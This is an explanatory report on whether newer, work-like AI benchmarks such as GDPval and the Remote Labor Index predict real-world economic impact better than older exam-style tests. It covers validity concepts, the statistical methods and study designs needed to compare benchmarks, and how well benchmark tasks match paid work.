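# Do newer AI benchmarks predict real-world impact better than older ones did?

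## What the gap is and how AI tests have changed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and investors, officials and forecasters treat those scores as a sign of what the model will do once people put it to work. They want to know about real-world impact, meaning a measured effect of deployed AI on an outcome people care about, such as time saved, output, revenue, jobs, health or harm. The scores have often looked much more impressive than the effects. Since about 2024, test builders have responded by moving from exam questions towards paid professional tasks and live deployments, but it is unclear whether scores now predict impact better.

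In early 2025, the best models could resolve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. Around the same time, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which experienced developers took longer to finish their work with AI tools than without them. Both results can be right, because the benchmark covers only part of what developers do. A 2025 review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether a model can find its way around a Python codebase and fix small, well-described problems. Five code repositories supplied over 80% of the samples, and all of the code was public, so models had probably been trained on much of it.

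Two terms from psychological testing help describe what may have gone wrong. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its builders say it measures. SWE-bench Verified has fair construct validity as a test of small Python fixes, but much less as a test of "software engineering". Predictive validity is how well differences in score predict differences in a real-world outcome, such as whether people get more done with a model that scores ten points higher, and how much more. A test can have either without the other. A vocabulary quiz might measure nothing that customers pay for and still predict quite well which model will earn more revenue, because models that are good at vocabulary tend to be good at everything.

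### What a closing gap could mean

People who say that the gap between benchmarks and reality is closing could mean any of three things. The first is a smaller level gap, which is the difference between the result a reader expects from a score and the result somebody measures against a real-world standard. The second is a smaller trend gap, which is the difference between how fast scores rise and how fast real-world results improve. The third is higher predictive validity. These three can vary independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose four models take three tests, and we also know what share of real jobs each model finishes to a client's satisfaction.

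| | Real jobs done acceptably (%) | Old test (%) | Harder test (%) | Well-ordered test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 60 | 6 | 65 |
| Model B | 4 | 70 | 7 | 80 |
| Model C | 2 | 80 | 8 | 70 |
| Model D | 3 | 90 | 9 | 75 |
| Average level gap (points) | | 72.5 | 5 | 70 |
| Correlation with real jobs | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The level gap in the table is the average test score minus the average share of real jobs, which naively treats a score of 60% as 60% of the work. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 1 means that differences in score line up exactly with differences in outcome. The harder test has a level gap of 5 points, compared with 72.5 for the old test, but its correlation is the same because every score is just the old score divided by ten. The harder test therefore adds no information for somebody choosing between the four models. The well-ordered test would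 help a great deal with that choice, although its level gap is almost as bad as the old test's.

Real tests have the same ambiguity. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, consists of knowledge-work projects that would take a person weeks, with the relevant facts scattered over thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Nobody will expect a model with that score to replace a department, so the level gap is small. But the low score isn't evidence that AA-Briefcase ranks models by usefulness any better than an exam does.

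A small level gap can grow. The best initial score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, was 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. (Evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but the score would be 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.) Unless the amount of freelance work that clients give to AI grew at a similar pace, a trend gap opened on a test whose builders had taken great care to make it realistic.

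There can also be a large level gap with no trend gap. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that this is probably roughly the current situation. On this view, a "messiness tax" shortens the tasks models can handle when they move from the benchmark to the workplace, and it may do so by a constant factor. For example, if models can handle tasks only a quarter as long at work, a model that can do one-hour tasks on the benchmark can do fifteen-minute tasks at work. When the benchmark figure doubles to two hours, the work figure doubles to thirty minutes, so work stays two doublings behind for as long as the tax is fixed. The level gap is then constant as a ratio but grows from 45 minutes to 90 in absolute terms, so whether it is growing depends on which measure is used. The essay offers the constant tax as a personal hunch, and it describes the field experiments so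 far as very limited, with mixed results.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam says he thinks the trend gap is real and widening. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google about how staff use AI on their own work. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. This supports his view, but he compares the data with extrapolations and a published forecast scenario, AI 2027, as well as with scores that models have achieved, so some of the widening could come from errors in the forecasts rather than in the benchmark.

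Any claim about a trend gap also needs units, and most benchmarks don't have natural ones. It's unclear whether going from 40% to 50% on a test is a bigger or smaller advance than going from 80% to 90%, and a trend that looks straight on one scale will curve on another. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes this point at length; its author claims no background in statistics, but the argument doesn't require one. METR's horizon partly avoids this problem because minutes of human work mean something outside the test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit a statistical model that places each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one numerical scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. This gives a much longer and steadier series than any single benchmark could, but the scale still measures test performance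 and doesn't show how many points equal an hour saved.

The problem affects predictive validity less. If the question is only whether the higher-scoring model is also more useful, stretching or squeezing the scale makes no difference as long as the models stay in the same order.

### How the targets moved

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, wrote a critique of AI benchmarks in about 2019. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2026, he recalled that it wasn't clear at the time that benchmarks correlated with anything, and said he thinks they are now better than ever. This is the impression of someone who builds benchmarks for a living, not a measurement, but what people test has clearly changed.

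Some older benchmarks were language puzzles. A Winograd schema, for instance, is a sentence in which the reader needs everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the reader has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Later benchmarks were more like exams. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. GPQA, from late 2023, has graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and tested on one another, so that a web search alone would not give the answer away.

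SWE-bench gives models software work instead of exam questions. The model receives a real bug report and the project's code, and the scoring software runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. One version, SWE-bench Verified, was the industry's standard coding benchmark until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. According to *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on what benchmarks measure, OpenAI had concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

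The next benchmarks tested whether AI could produce professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take a professional about a day and mostly end in a written document. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. Both depend on human graders because, as Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points out, tasks that matter in the real world don't often have short answers that are simply right or wrong.

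The newest benchmarks are even closer to ordinary work. In software, some require code that a team could keep maintaining, as well as code that passes tests. Epoch AI has started giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) singles out Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. It also notes that most benchmarking to date has been about narrow tasks, so realistic benchmarks have added to the narrow ones more than they have replaced them.

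Two pressures have driven this movement. Test builders want tasks that matter and, for reasons unrelated to impact, they also need tasks that models still fail. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, shows both pressures. Experts devised its tasks and, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, optimised them to be hard for models. Choosing tasks for difficulty guarantees low scores at launch, and therefore a small level gap, whether or not value depends on those tasks.

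More realistic tests also make it harder to compare models. A café is about as realistic as a test can get, but it produces one result at a time, under conditions that nobody can repeat exactly for the next model. Epoch AI expects that this kind of testing may take the form of repeated case studies. That would make predictive validity hard to estimate, because the estimate requires many models with both a score and an outcome.

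### Why scores ran ahead of impact

*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, argues that researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, most people who worked on language models didn't consider them candidates for economically useful work, because the models were nowhere near capable of it. A test that reproduced a week of an accountant's job would have been expensive, and every model would have scored zero. So researchers built cheap, simple proxy tests that were within reach of the models of the time and could measure progress from one model to the next. The models then improved so quickly that these tests went out of date before anyone had built better ones.

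*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three related reasons for the gap. Benchmark builders often calibrate their tests against earlier AI systems instead of human performance, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the tests.

If the 2025 account is right, spending more and testing real work should make scores start to track impact. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, is less sure. He said in the 2026 podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than had arrived by the time models scored around 50%. He allows that he may have been naive, but he has seen the pattern recur and suspects that long, messy work may be inherently difficult to turn into a form that anyone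 can score. His example is GDPval, which OpenAI presented as something like a leading indicator of automation. He doesn't see that automation in the productivity statistics.

Burnham argues that nobody should have expected it from GDPval. Its tasks are self-contained: the model gets the documents it needs and returns a file. A high score is good evidence that people can hand over tasks of that kind, but weak evidence about whole jobs. Even very short work may not be self-contained. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examines what kept AI from handling emails its author had received. For one email, the AI would have needed to know whether he wanted a job and what his schedule was, and for another, what he had discussed with a colleague earlier. The main obstacle in those cases was not difficulty but a lack of context, which benchmark tasks include and emails mostly don't.

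More realistic tests do seem to have corrected the worst overreading of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index of general capability. This is progress on the level gap but not on predictive validity, because a pass mark that every model misses can't by itself show which model is more useful at work.

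A rival explanation is that adoption is slow because firms take time to find uses for a new tool and reorganise work around it. On this view, impact would lag behind even a perfect benchmark. Burnham thinks the economic value of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have taken a good while to spread even if AI progress had stopped there.

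## How to test whether newer benchmarks predict impact better

Slow adoption and unrealistic tests would both make impact lag behind benchmark scores, so we can't tell from the size of the gap which one is responsible. Predictive validity is easier to test because it only requires comparing models with one another. If firms are slow to adopt AI in general, every model has less impact, but the models' ranking by impact stays mostly the same.

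In the basic design, a researcher runs the same set of models on an older benchmark, such as MMLU, and a newer one, such as GDPval. She then measures one outcome outside the tests for each model, such as how much time accountants save when they work with it. Finally, she calculates how strongly each benchmark's scores correlate with that outcome across the models, and checks whether the newer benchmark's correlation is higher by more than chance would explain.

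Machine translation researchers have done something similar every year since 2007. At the Conference on Machine Translation, people judge the output of competing systems, and researchers check how closely automatic scoring formulas agree with those judgements. The statistical problem is the same, although ratings of translations aren't real-world impact. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn reanalysed the conference's data in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) and found several ways such a comparison can mislead.

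### Why the models have to be the same

It would be easier to compare an old benchmark's correlation with some outcome in 2022 to a new benchmark's correlation with that outcome in 2026, but any difference could also come from changes in the models and their users. Here is an invented example.

| Correlation with the outcome | Models from 2022 | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 0.75 | 0.45 |
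| New test | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Among the 2026 models, the new test predicts impact better than the old one, even though the historical comparison (0.75 against 0.60) suggests that benchmarks have become worse predictors. The old test now predicts less well because most recent models score near its maximum. The new test predicts poorly for the 2022 models because nearly all of them score close to zero.

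Comparing 0.75 with 0.60 shows whether this year's scores deserve more trust than scores did in 2022. But changes in models and users might account for the whole difference, so we can't attribute it to test builders. Comparing the two numbers in the right-hand column shows whether the move to professional tasks helped.

Something like this happened with BLEU, a formula that scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human judgement for English and German changed each year between 2006 and 2016. They suggest that the mix of systems may explain the low correlations in the early years. Some strong systems then relied on hand-written rules, and BLEU tends to give such systems low scores. By 2016 few were left. If so, comparing BLEU in 2008 with a newer formula in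 2016 would partly have measured the decline of rule-based translation.

### Removing the effect of release date

Even when the models are the same, scores and outcomes both tend to rise with time. A model from 2026 will usually beat a model from 2023 on any test, and it will usually be more useful too. Almost any benchmark will therefore correlate with almost any good outcome, including a benchmark that has nothing to do with the work in question. This is release-date confounding, and the standard correction is a partial correlation:

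r(xy.z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / sqrt((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Here x is the score, y is the outcome and z is the release date. The result, r(xy.z), is the correlation between score and outcome after subtracting each one's straight-line trend over time.

Suppose the old test correlates 0.70 with the outcome and the new test 0.80. Suppose also that the outcome correlates 0.90 with release date and both tests correlate 0.71 with it, which is roughly the figure *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found for the main factor behind scores on one leaderboard. For the old test, the top of the fraction is 0.70 − 0.71 × 0.90 = 0.061 and the bottom is 0.307, so the partial correlation is about 0.20. For the new test, the top is 0.161 and the bottom is the same, so the partial correlation is about 0.52. Although both raw correlations are high, the old test accounts for only 4% of the variation in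 outcome among models of the same age, and the new one for 27%.

These results are fragile because dividing by about 0.3 turns an error of 0.03 in a raw correlation into an error of about 0.1 in the partial correlation. If the old test had correlated 0.64 with the outcome instead of 0.70, its partial correlation would have been zero.

Whether the correction is right also depends on the reader. Better data, better training methods and other improvements arrive with newer models, so correcting for release date removes real progress along with any coincidence. A buyer choosing between this month's models should look at the corrected correlations, 0.20 and 0.52, since all her options are about the same age. A forecaster who wants to know what another three years of rising scores will bring needs the trend over time, which the correction removes. The raw correlation includes that trend, but it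 doesn't show whether the scores and the outcome will keep rising together.

### How many models the test needs

Even a difference as large as that between correlations of 0.20 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. If the two correlations came from separate sets of models, each set would need about 58 models for this difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference this large, each set would need about 110.

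Fortunately, the two correlations come from the same models and the same outcome, so part of the error in one also appears in the other and cancels when the researcher subtracts them. If the people who worked with one model happened to be unusually skilled, for example, that would distort the comparison for both benchmarks. Tests for dependent correlations take account of this. Williams' test uses the formula

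t = (r2 − r1) × sqrt( (n − 3)(1 + r12) / (2R + m²(1 − r12)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) )

where r1 and r2 are the two benchmarks' correlations with the outcome, r12 is their correlation with each other, m is the average of r1 and r2, and n is the number of models. R stands for 1 − r1² − r2² − r12² + 2 × r1 × r2 × r12. The researcher compares t with a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. If she uses partial correlations that adjust for release date, she enters n as one less than the number of models.

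The result depends heavily on how closely the two benchmarks agree. The next table shows how many models are needed for the difference in the example to be significant.

| Correlation between the two tests | The same, adjusted for release date | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.19 | 51 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 28 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 15 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because the average pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data has a correlation of 0.79. These are still minimum figures, and a study would need 1.5 to 2 times as many models to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

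Steiger's test makes the same comparison after transforming the correlations so that their errors are closer to a bell curve. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, ran ten such tests on simulated data. Five of them, including Williams' and Steiger's, gave false positives at about the intended rate, and Williams' performed best overall. García‐Pérez also warns against the common shortcut of testing whether each correlation differs from zero and comparing the results. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 isn't, but this doesn't show that the two differ from each other.

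None of the ten tests worked well on every kind of lopsided data. That matters for outcomes such as revenue, where a few models may earn most of the total. Taking logarithms of the revenue helps. So does resampling, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth use in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021). The researcher draws models at random from her sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations. She does this thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the differences doesn't include zero, she has reasonable evidence that one benchmark predicts better. *cocor*, a free package for the statistical software R, runs the formula-based tests using only the correlations and the number of models.

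Counting leaderboard entries overstates the number of models in a dataset, because leaderboards list the same model several times under different settings. The 96 entries in Zhu's main sample, for example, represent only 89 models. Models from the same company also tend to share data and training methods, so a researcher learns less from ten of them than from ten models made by different companies.

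Small samples can produce strange results. Mathur and colleagues looked at groups of four neighbouring systems for German to English translation. BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, and −1 for the top four. Outliers can also mislead. Among 22 systems for English to German, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 and a newer formula, YiSi-1, had 0.99. Without two systems of very different quality from the rest, the correlations fell to 0.81 and 0.92. YiSi-1 was clearly better at telling the remaining systems apart, but the two outliers had hidden this. Including one tiny model from 2020 in a panel of recent ones would risk the same mistake.

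Ho and colleagues had this sample-size problem when they checked how well individual benchmarks predict METR's time horizon. GPQA accounted for 75% of the variation between models. FrontierMath, a newer set of very difficult mathematics problems, accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and they caution that high figures are easy to get with so few models. They used about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the rest to check it, which would leave four for checking FrontierMath. For 20 of their 38 benchmarks, fewer than five models overlapped with METR's data. The time horizon is also a test result, so even a reliable figure would not show how well a benchmark predicts real-world impact.

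### Saturation, noise and other distortions

Saturation lowers an old test's correlation with real-world outcomes, even if that correlation was once high. Imagine a test with 200 questions, on which models' true scores (what they would get with unlimited questions of the same kind) correlate 0.80 with some outcome. When models score around 50%, luck in the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, this noise lowers the observed correlation only slightly, to 0.77. A few years later, models score around 94% on the same test. The standard error has fallen to 1.7 points, but the standard deviation of the true scores has fallen to 1.5. More than half of the variation in scores is now due to luck, and the observed correlation is 0.53, even though true scores still correlate 0.80 with the outcome.

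These figures assume a perfectly reliable outcome and follow from the rule that the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of variation that isn't noise. The problem is also common. Zhu cites Akhtar and colleagues, who found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

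A new benchmark could therefore predict impact better than an old one just by being harder. To find out whether realism helps, the researcher should add a third test that is new and difficult but looks like an exam. If it predicts the outcome as well as the realistic test does, realism probably didn't make the difference.

Noise can also lower the newer test's correlation with impact. Realistic tasks are expensive to write and grade, so there tend to be fewer of them. With the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, a score of 16% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so two models that score 13% and 16% may well be equally good. A researcher can correct the correlation for noise with the rule above, but the corrected figure estimates how well a much longer version of the test would predict impact. The uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing a model from existing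 scores.

Errors in the outcome, by contrast, lower both correlations, which makes any difference harder to see but doesn't favour either test. These errors can be very large. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked 243 programmers, most of them students, to solve short coding tasks with one of several models or with none. Average times per task had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, so with about 30 people per group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of roughly 40 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differed by only 18 seconds in the time they saved, so the experiment couldn't show which was more useful.

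Because scores have no natural unit, the researcher may prefer to correlate the models' ranks instead of their scores. But swapping two models that are a tenth of a point apart then counts as much as swapping two neighbours that are ten points apart. The translation conference dropped rank correlations in 2014 for this reason, and accepted that score correlations are more sensitive to outliers. Reporting both seems sensible.

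Scores also depend on the harness, meaning the software, tools and limits a model runs with during a test. Much of the data that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources came from tests that used different harnesses for different models on the same benchmark, so some of the apparent differences between models are differences between harnesses. Harnesses also complicate the comparison of old and new benchmarks if only the new one lets models use a browser and a file system. If people in the outcome study have those tools too, the new benchmark might predict better because of its harness rather than its tasks. Running the old questions in the new harness would help separate the two effects.

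Finally, effects take time to appear. Comparing models by total revenue to date would make older ones look more useful because they have had longer to attract customers. The researcher can instead measure every model over the same period after release, such as its first 90 days, but this misses uses that firms take longer to develop. It also doesn't work for a model whose maker replaces it after 60 days.

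### Which outcome to measure

Time saved under random assignment is the easiest outcome to interpret, because groups doing the same tasks should differ only by chance and by the model they use. Mozannar and colleagues randomly assigned programmers to models, except for a GPT-4o group they added later. Programmers using the larger of two versions of Code Llama, Meta's family of coding models, were 23% faster than those using the smaller one. The larger version scored 19% higher on HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but its users were only 8% faster. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that higher scores may eventually stop saving more time, but the confidence interval for the 8% estimate runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so the data are also compatible with a substantial gain.

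Such experiments are limited because the tasks are short and somebody has to choose them. They also need to measure quality as well as time, because the two can show different results. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of thirteen models or no AI. People took 8% less time for each year later that a model was released, but the quality of their work didn't improve from one model generation to the next, even though the quality of the models' unaided output did. A benchmark could therefore have predicted the time saved in this experiment without predicting quality at all.

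Whether people accept the work is much easier to record, because coding tools already log which suggestions people take, but it can be badly misleading. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted 5% of suggestions from the larger Code Llama and 9% from the smaller one, although only the larger one saved time. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but there's no sign that programmers accepted more of the larger model's suggestions. The larger model was slow to reply in chat, and many users complained that its suggestions ignored the context. How often accepted code was still there a minute later agreed better with the time savings. A client accepting and paying for a finished project is stronger evidence than a programmer accepting a suggestion, but clients can also miss faults that take months to appear.

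Retention measures whether people keep using a model. They judge it on their own work over weeks or months, so retention can reflect benefits that no experimenter thought to include. But people also keep using a model out of habit, because their employer pays for it, or because it's pleasant to talk to.

Spending shows how much customers will pay for a model, and it lets us add up very different uses in a single unit. But it also reflects price, marketing and which software the model comes bundled with. Some customers also read leaderboards, and if they buy whichever model scores highest on a famous benchmark, that benchmark will predict spending even if the model does nothing for them. This would give an old, well-known benchmark an unfair advantage over a new one that few buyers have heard of.

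Harm belongs on the list because a model that saves more time may also do more damage, and the other outcomes might not reveal it. Serious harms are rare, so most models will have none and the correlation will depend on a few incidents. The count also has to be relative to use, since the most popular model may have the most incidents even if it's the safest. Some harms are slower and less visible. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns against mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. A student who finishes an exercise faster with AI may learn less from it, and a study that measures only the exercise will record a benefit.

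For these reasons, it would be a mistake to combine all the outcomes into one index of impact. The researcher should choose an outcome before looking at any correlations, because with two benchmarks and five outcomes, there's a good chance the newer benchmark will come out ahead on at least one.

### Getting causal evidence

Merali's design assigns models to people at random, which removes an important source of bias. If people chose their own models, those with the hardest work might pick the newest one and make it look worse than it is. The scores are still not randomised, because the models differ in many ways besides their results on a given test. Adding more people makes the estimate for each model more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

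The same approach can work inside a real company. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) describes a workplace experiment that compared an existing support bot with two new versions, one based on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. This is more realistic than a set of invented tasks, but two models are too few to show which benchmark predicts better, because every benchmark on which GPT-4 scores higher leads to the same prediction. Assigning different models is also more practical than comparing AI with no AI, because nobody has to give up the technology. In METR's second experiment with developers, having to work without AI led to serious selection effects.

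Staggered releases can provide evidence when a company won't assign models at random. Suppose it gives a new model to half of its offices in March and to the other half in June. Between those dates, output rises by 9% in the first group and 4% in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the new model caused the extra 5 percentage points. This is a difference-in-differences design, which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used in a 2023 study of AI tools at work. It largely addresses the release-date problem, because both groups are measured over the same months and gain the same general experience with AI.

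To compare benchmarks, a researcher would collect many such upgrades and record how much each one changed the score on the old benchmark, the score on the new benchmark and output. She would then check which change in score better predicts the change in output. The main danger is that companies often give new tools to their most enthusiastic teams first. Those teams might have improved faster anyway, so it's much better if the company chooses the order at random.

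### What researchers have run so far

A short search of research preprints found no study that compares how well an old benchmark and a new one predict a measured real-world outcome for the same models. One may exist, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* reports that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes people assume they represent, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) says that few if any benchmarks have established construct validity.

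Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran the closest study, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 models on four older common-sense benchmarks and four reworked versions, one of them their own, that filter out problematic questions or rephrase the originals. They also ran the models on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character with a mistaken belief will think. Then they compared how well each old benchmark and its replacement predicted performance on each task, and resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty in the differences.

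The reworked benchmarks were no better than the originals at predicting performance on the tasks. Most of the intervals for the difference in correlation included zero, and the clearest difference favoured an original. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, had a correlation of 0.88 with the mistaken-belief task, compared with 0.35 for its paraphrased version. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation with any of the tasks remained significant. That is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing, since 23 models are too few for so many controls.

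This is a useful warning that repairing a test doesn't necessarily make it more predictive. It applies less to GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because the reworked benchmarks were cleaner than the originals but no more like paid work. The outcomes they were used to predict were also tests, some with fewer than a hundred questions. Wan and colleagues, whose study Zhu summarises, used an outcome closer to real work. They tested whether their occupation-specific benchmarks predict GDPval scores better than general ones do. The occupation-specific benchmarks predicted as well or better in most comparisons, but the study had ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

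Merali's experiments measured what happened to people's work, but the 2025 study related the results to release dates and computing power instead of benchmark scores. An earlier experiment with translators, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), also used thirteen models. Access to AI cut the average time per task from ten minutes to just under seven, with no significant change in quality. Someone could look up or run two benchmarks for the models in either experiment and calculate how well each benchmark's scores correlate with the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* comes with a public dataset of scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which would help if it includes enough of the models from the experiments.

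However, thirteen models are too few for a firm answer. With that number, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.94. Merali had roughly 36 people in each group, so a similar experiment with 28 models would need about 1,000 people, twice as many as in 2025.

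## How closely benchmark tasks resemble paid work

Comparing benchmark tasks with the work that employers and clients pay for is a cheaper but weaker check than an experiment of that size. Resemblance doesn't prove that a benchmark predicts real-world impact, but people also read the scores as a sign of how much of a job AI could take over, and what the tasks leave out matters a lot for that purpose.

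### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the US labour market with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser. The comparison uses a list of 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and 41 skills, such as getting information. The list is based on O*NET, a government database of what workers in each occupation do. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled about 10,000 of the 72,342 benchmark tasks with every job family and skill they involved. People who checked a sample agreed with roughly nine in ten of its labels. Most disagreements came from vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as computing.

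The benchmarks lean heavily towards programming. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wang and colleagues' result this way: 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations hold 3.5% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of employment. Benchmarks therefore overrepresent this work by a factor of about eleven using the first jobs figure, or about five using the second.

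Benchmarks barely cover some kinds of work that people already do on computers. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Employers pay managers about $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice what they pay computer and mathematical workers, according to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study. Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders choose tasks mostly for convenience, favoring programming because its tasks are easy to specify clearly and the results are easy to check.

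The move to professional tasks has broadened what benchmarks test. GDPval covers 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills, while SWE-bench, a coding test, covers only three families.

These figures overstate coverage because a benchmark needs only one task in a job family to count as covering it. By this measure, GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, covers as many families as GDPval. Wan and colleagues give a stricter count, noting that GDPval's 44 occupations are less than 5% of all US occupations. That percentage understates GDPval's breadth, since its builders chose occupations with large total earnings, and people in those 44 earn about $3 trillion a year.

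A benchmark can cover every occupation cheaply if its tasks don't have to be real. Wan and colleagues had language models write questions that workers might ask, for all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They estimate their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's cost more than $500,000, but they say GDPval's tasks are higher quality and closer to what workers deliver. The study by Wang and colleagues includes only nine projects from the Remote Labor Index and none from APEX-Agents, so it can't show how those two benchmarks compare.

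### How three economic benchmarks work

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are all meant to measure economically valuable work, but they differ in almost every step between the task and the score.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
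| What the model gets | A request and any files it needs | A request and a simulated office full of files | A client's brief and the input files |
| Usual output | Office documents | A short written answer | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| Grader | Experts | An AI model with a checklist | Trained human evaluators |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a professional's version | Every item on the checklist is met | A reasonable client would accept it |
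| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings, as long as at least 60% of the occupation's tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's tasks based on work they had produced. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards that she finds on the web. The tasks take seven hours on average, but a few very long ones pull that figure up, and half of the 220 public tasks take five hours or less.

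Another professional from the same occupation grades the result by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabeled versions of the finished work, one of them by a human. Ranking usually takes over an hour, and two experts agree only 71% of the time. A score near 50% means rough parity with the professionals, because a model that matched them would win about as often as it lost. When the benchmark was released in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6% of tasks.

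Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time such a score could save. Suppose a professional asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time she needs to check the draft, w is the share of tasks on which the model beats a human, and H is the time she would need alone. For the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works 90 times faster than the professional, but she only gets through her work 1.12 times faster.

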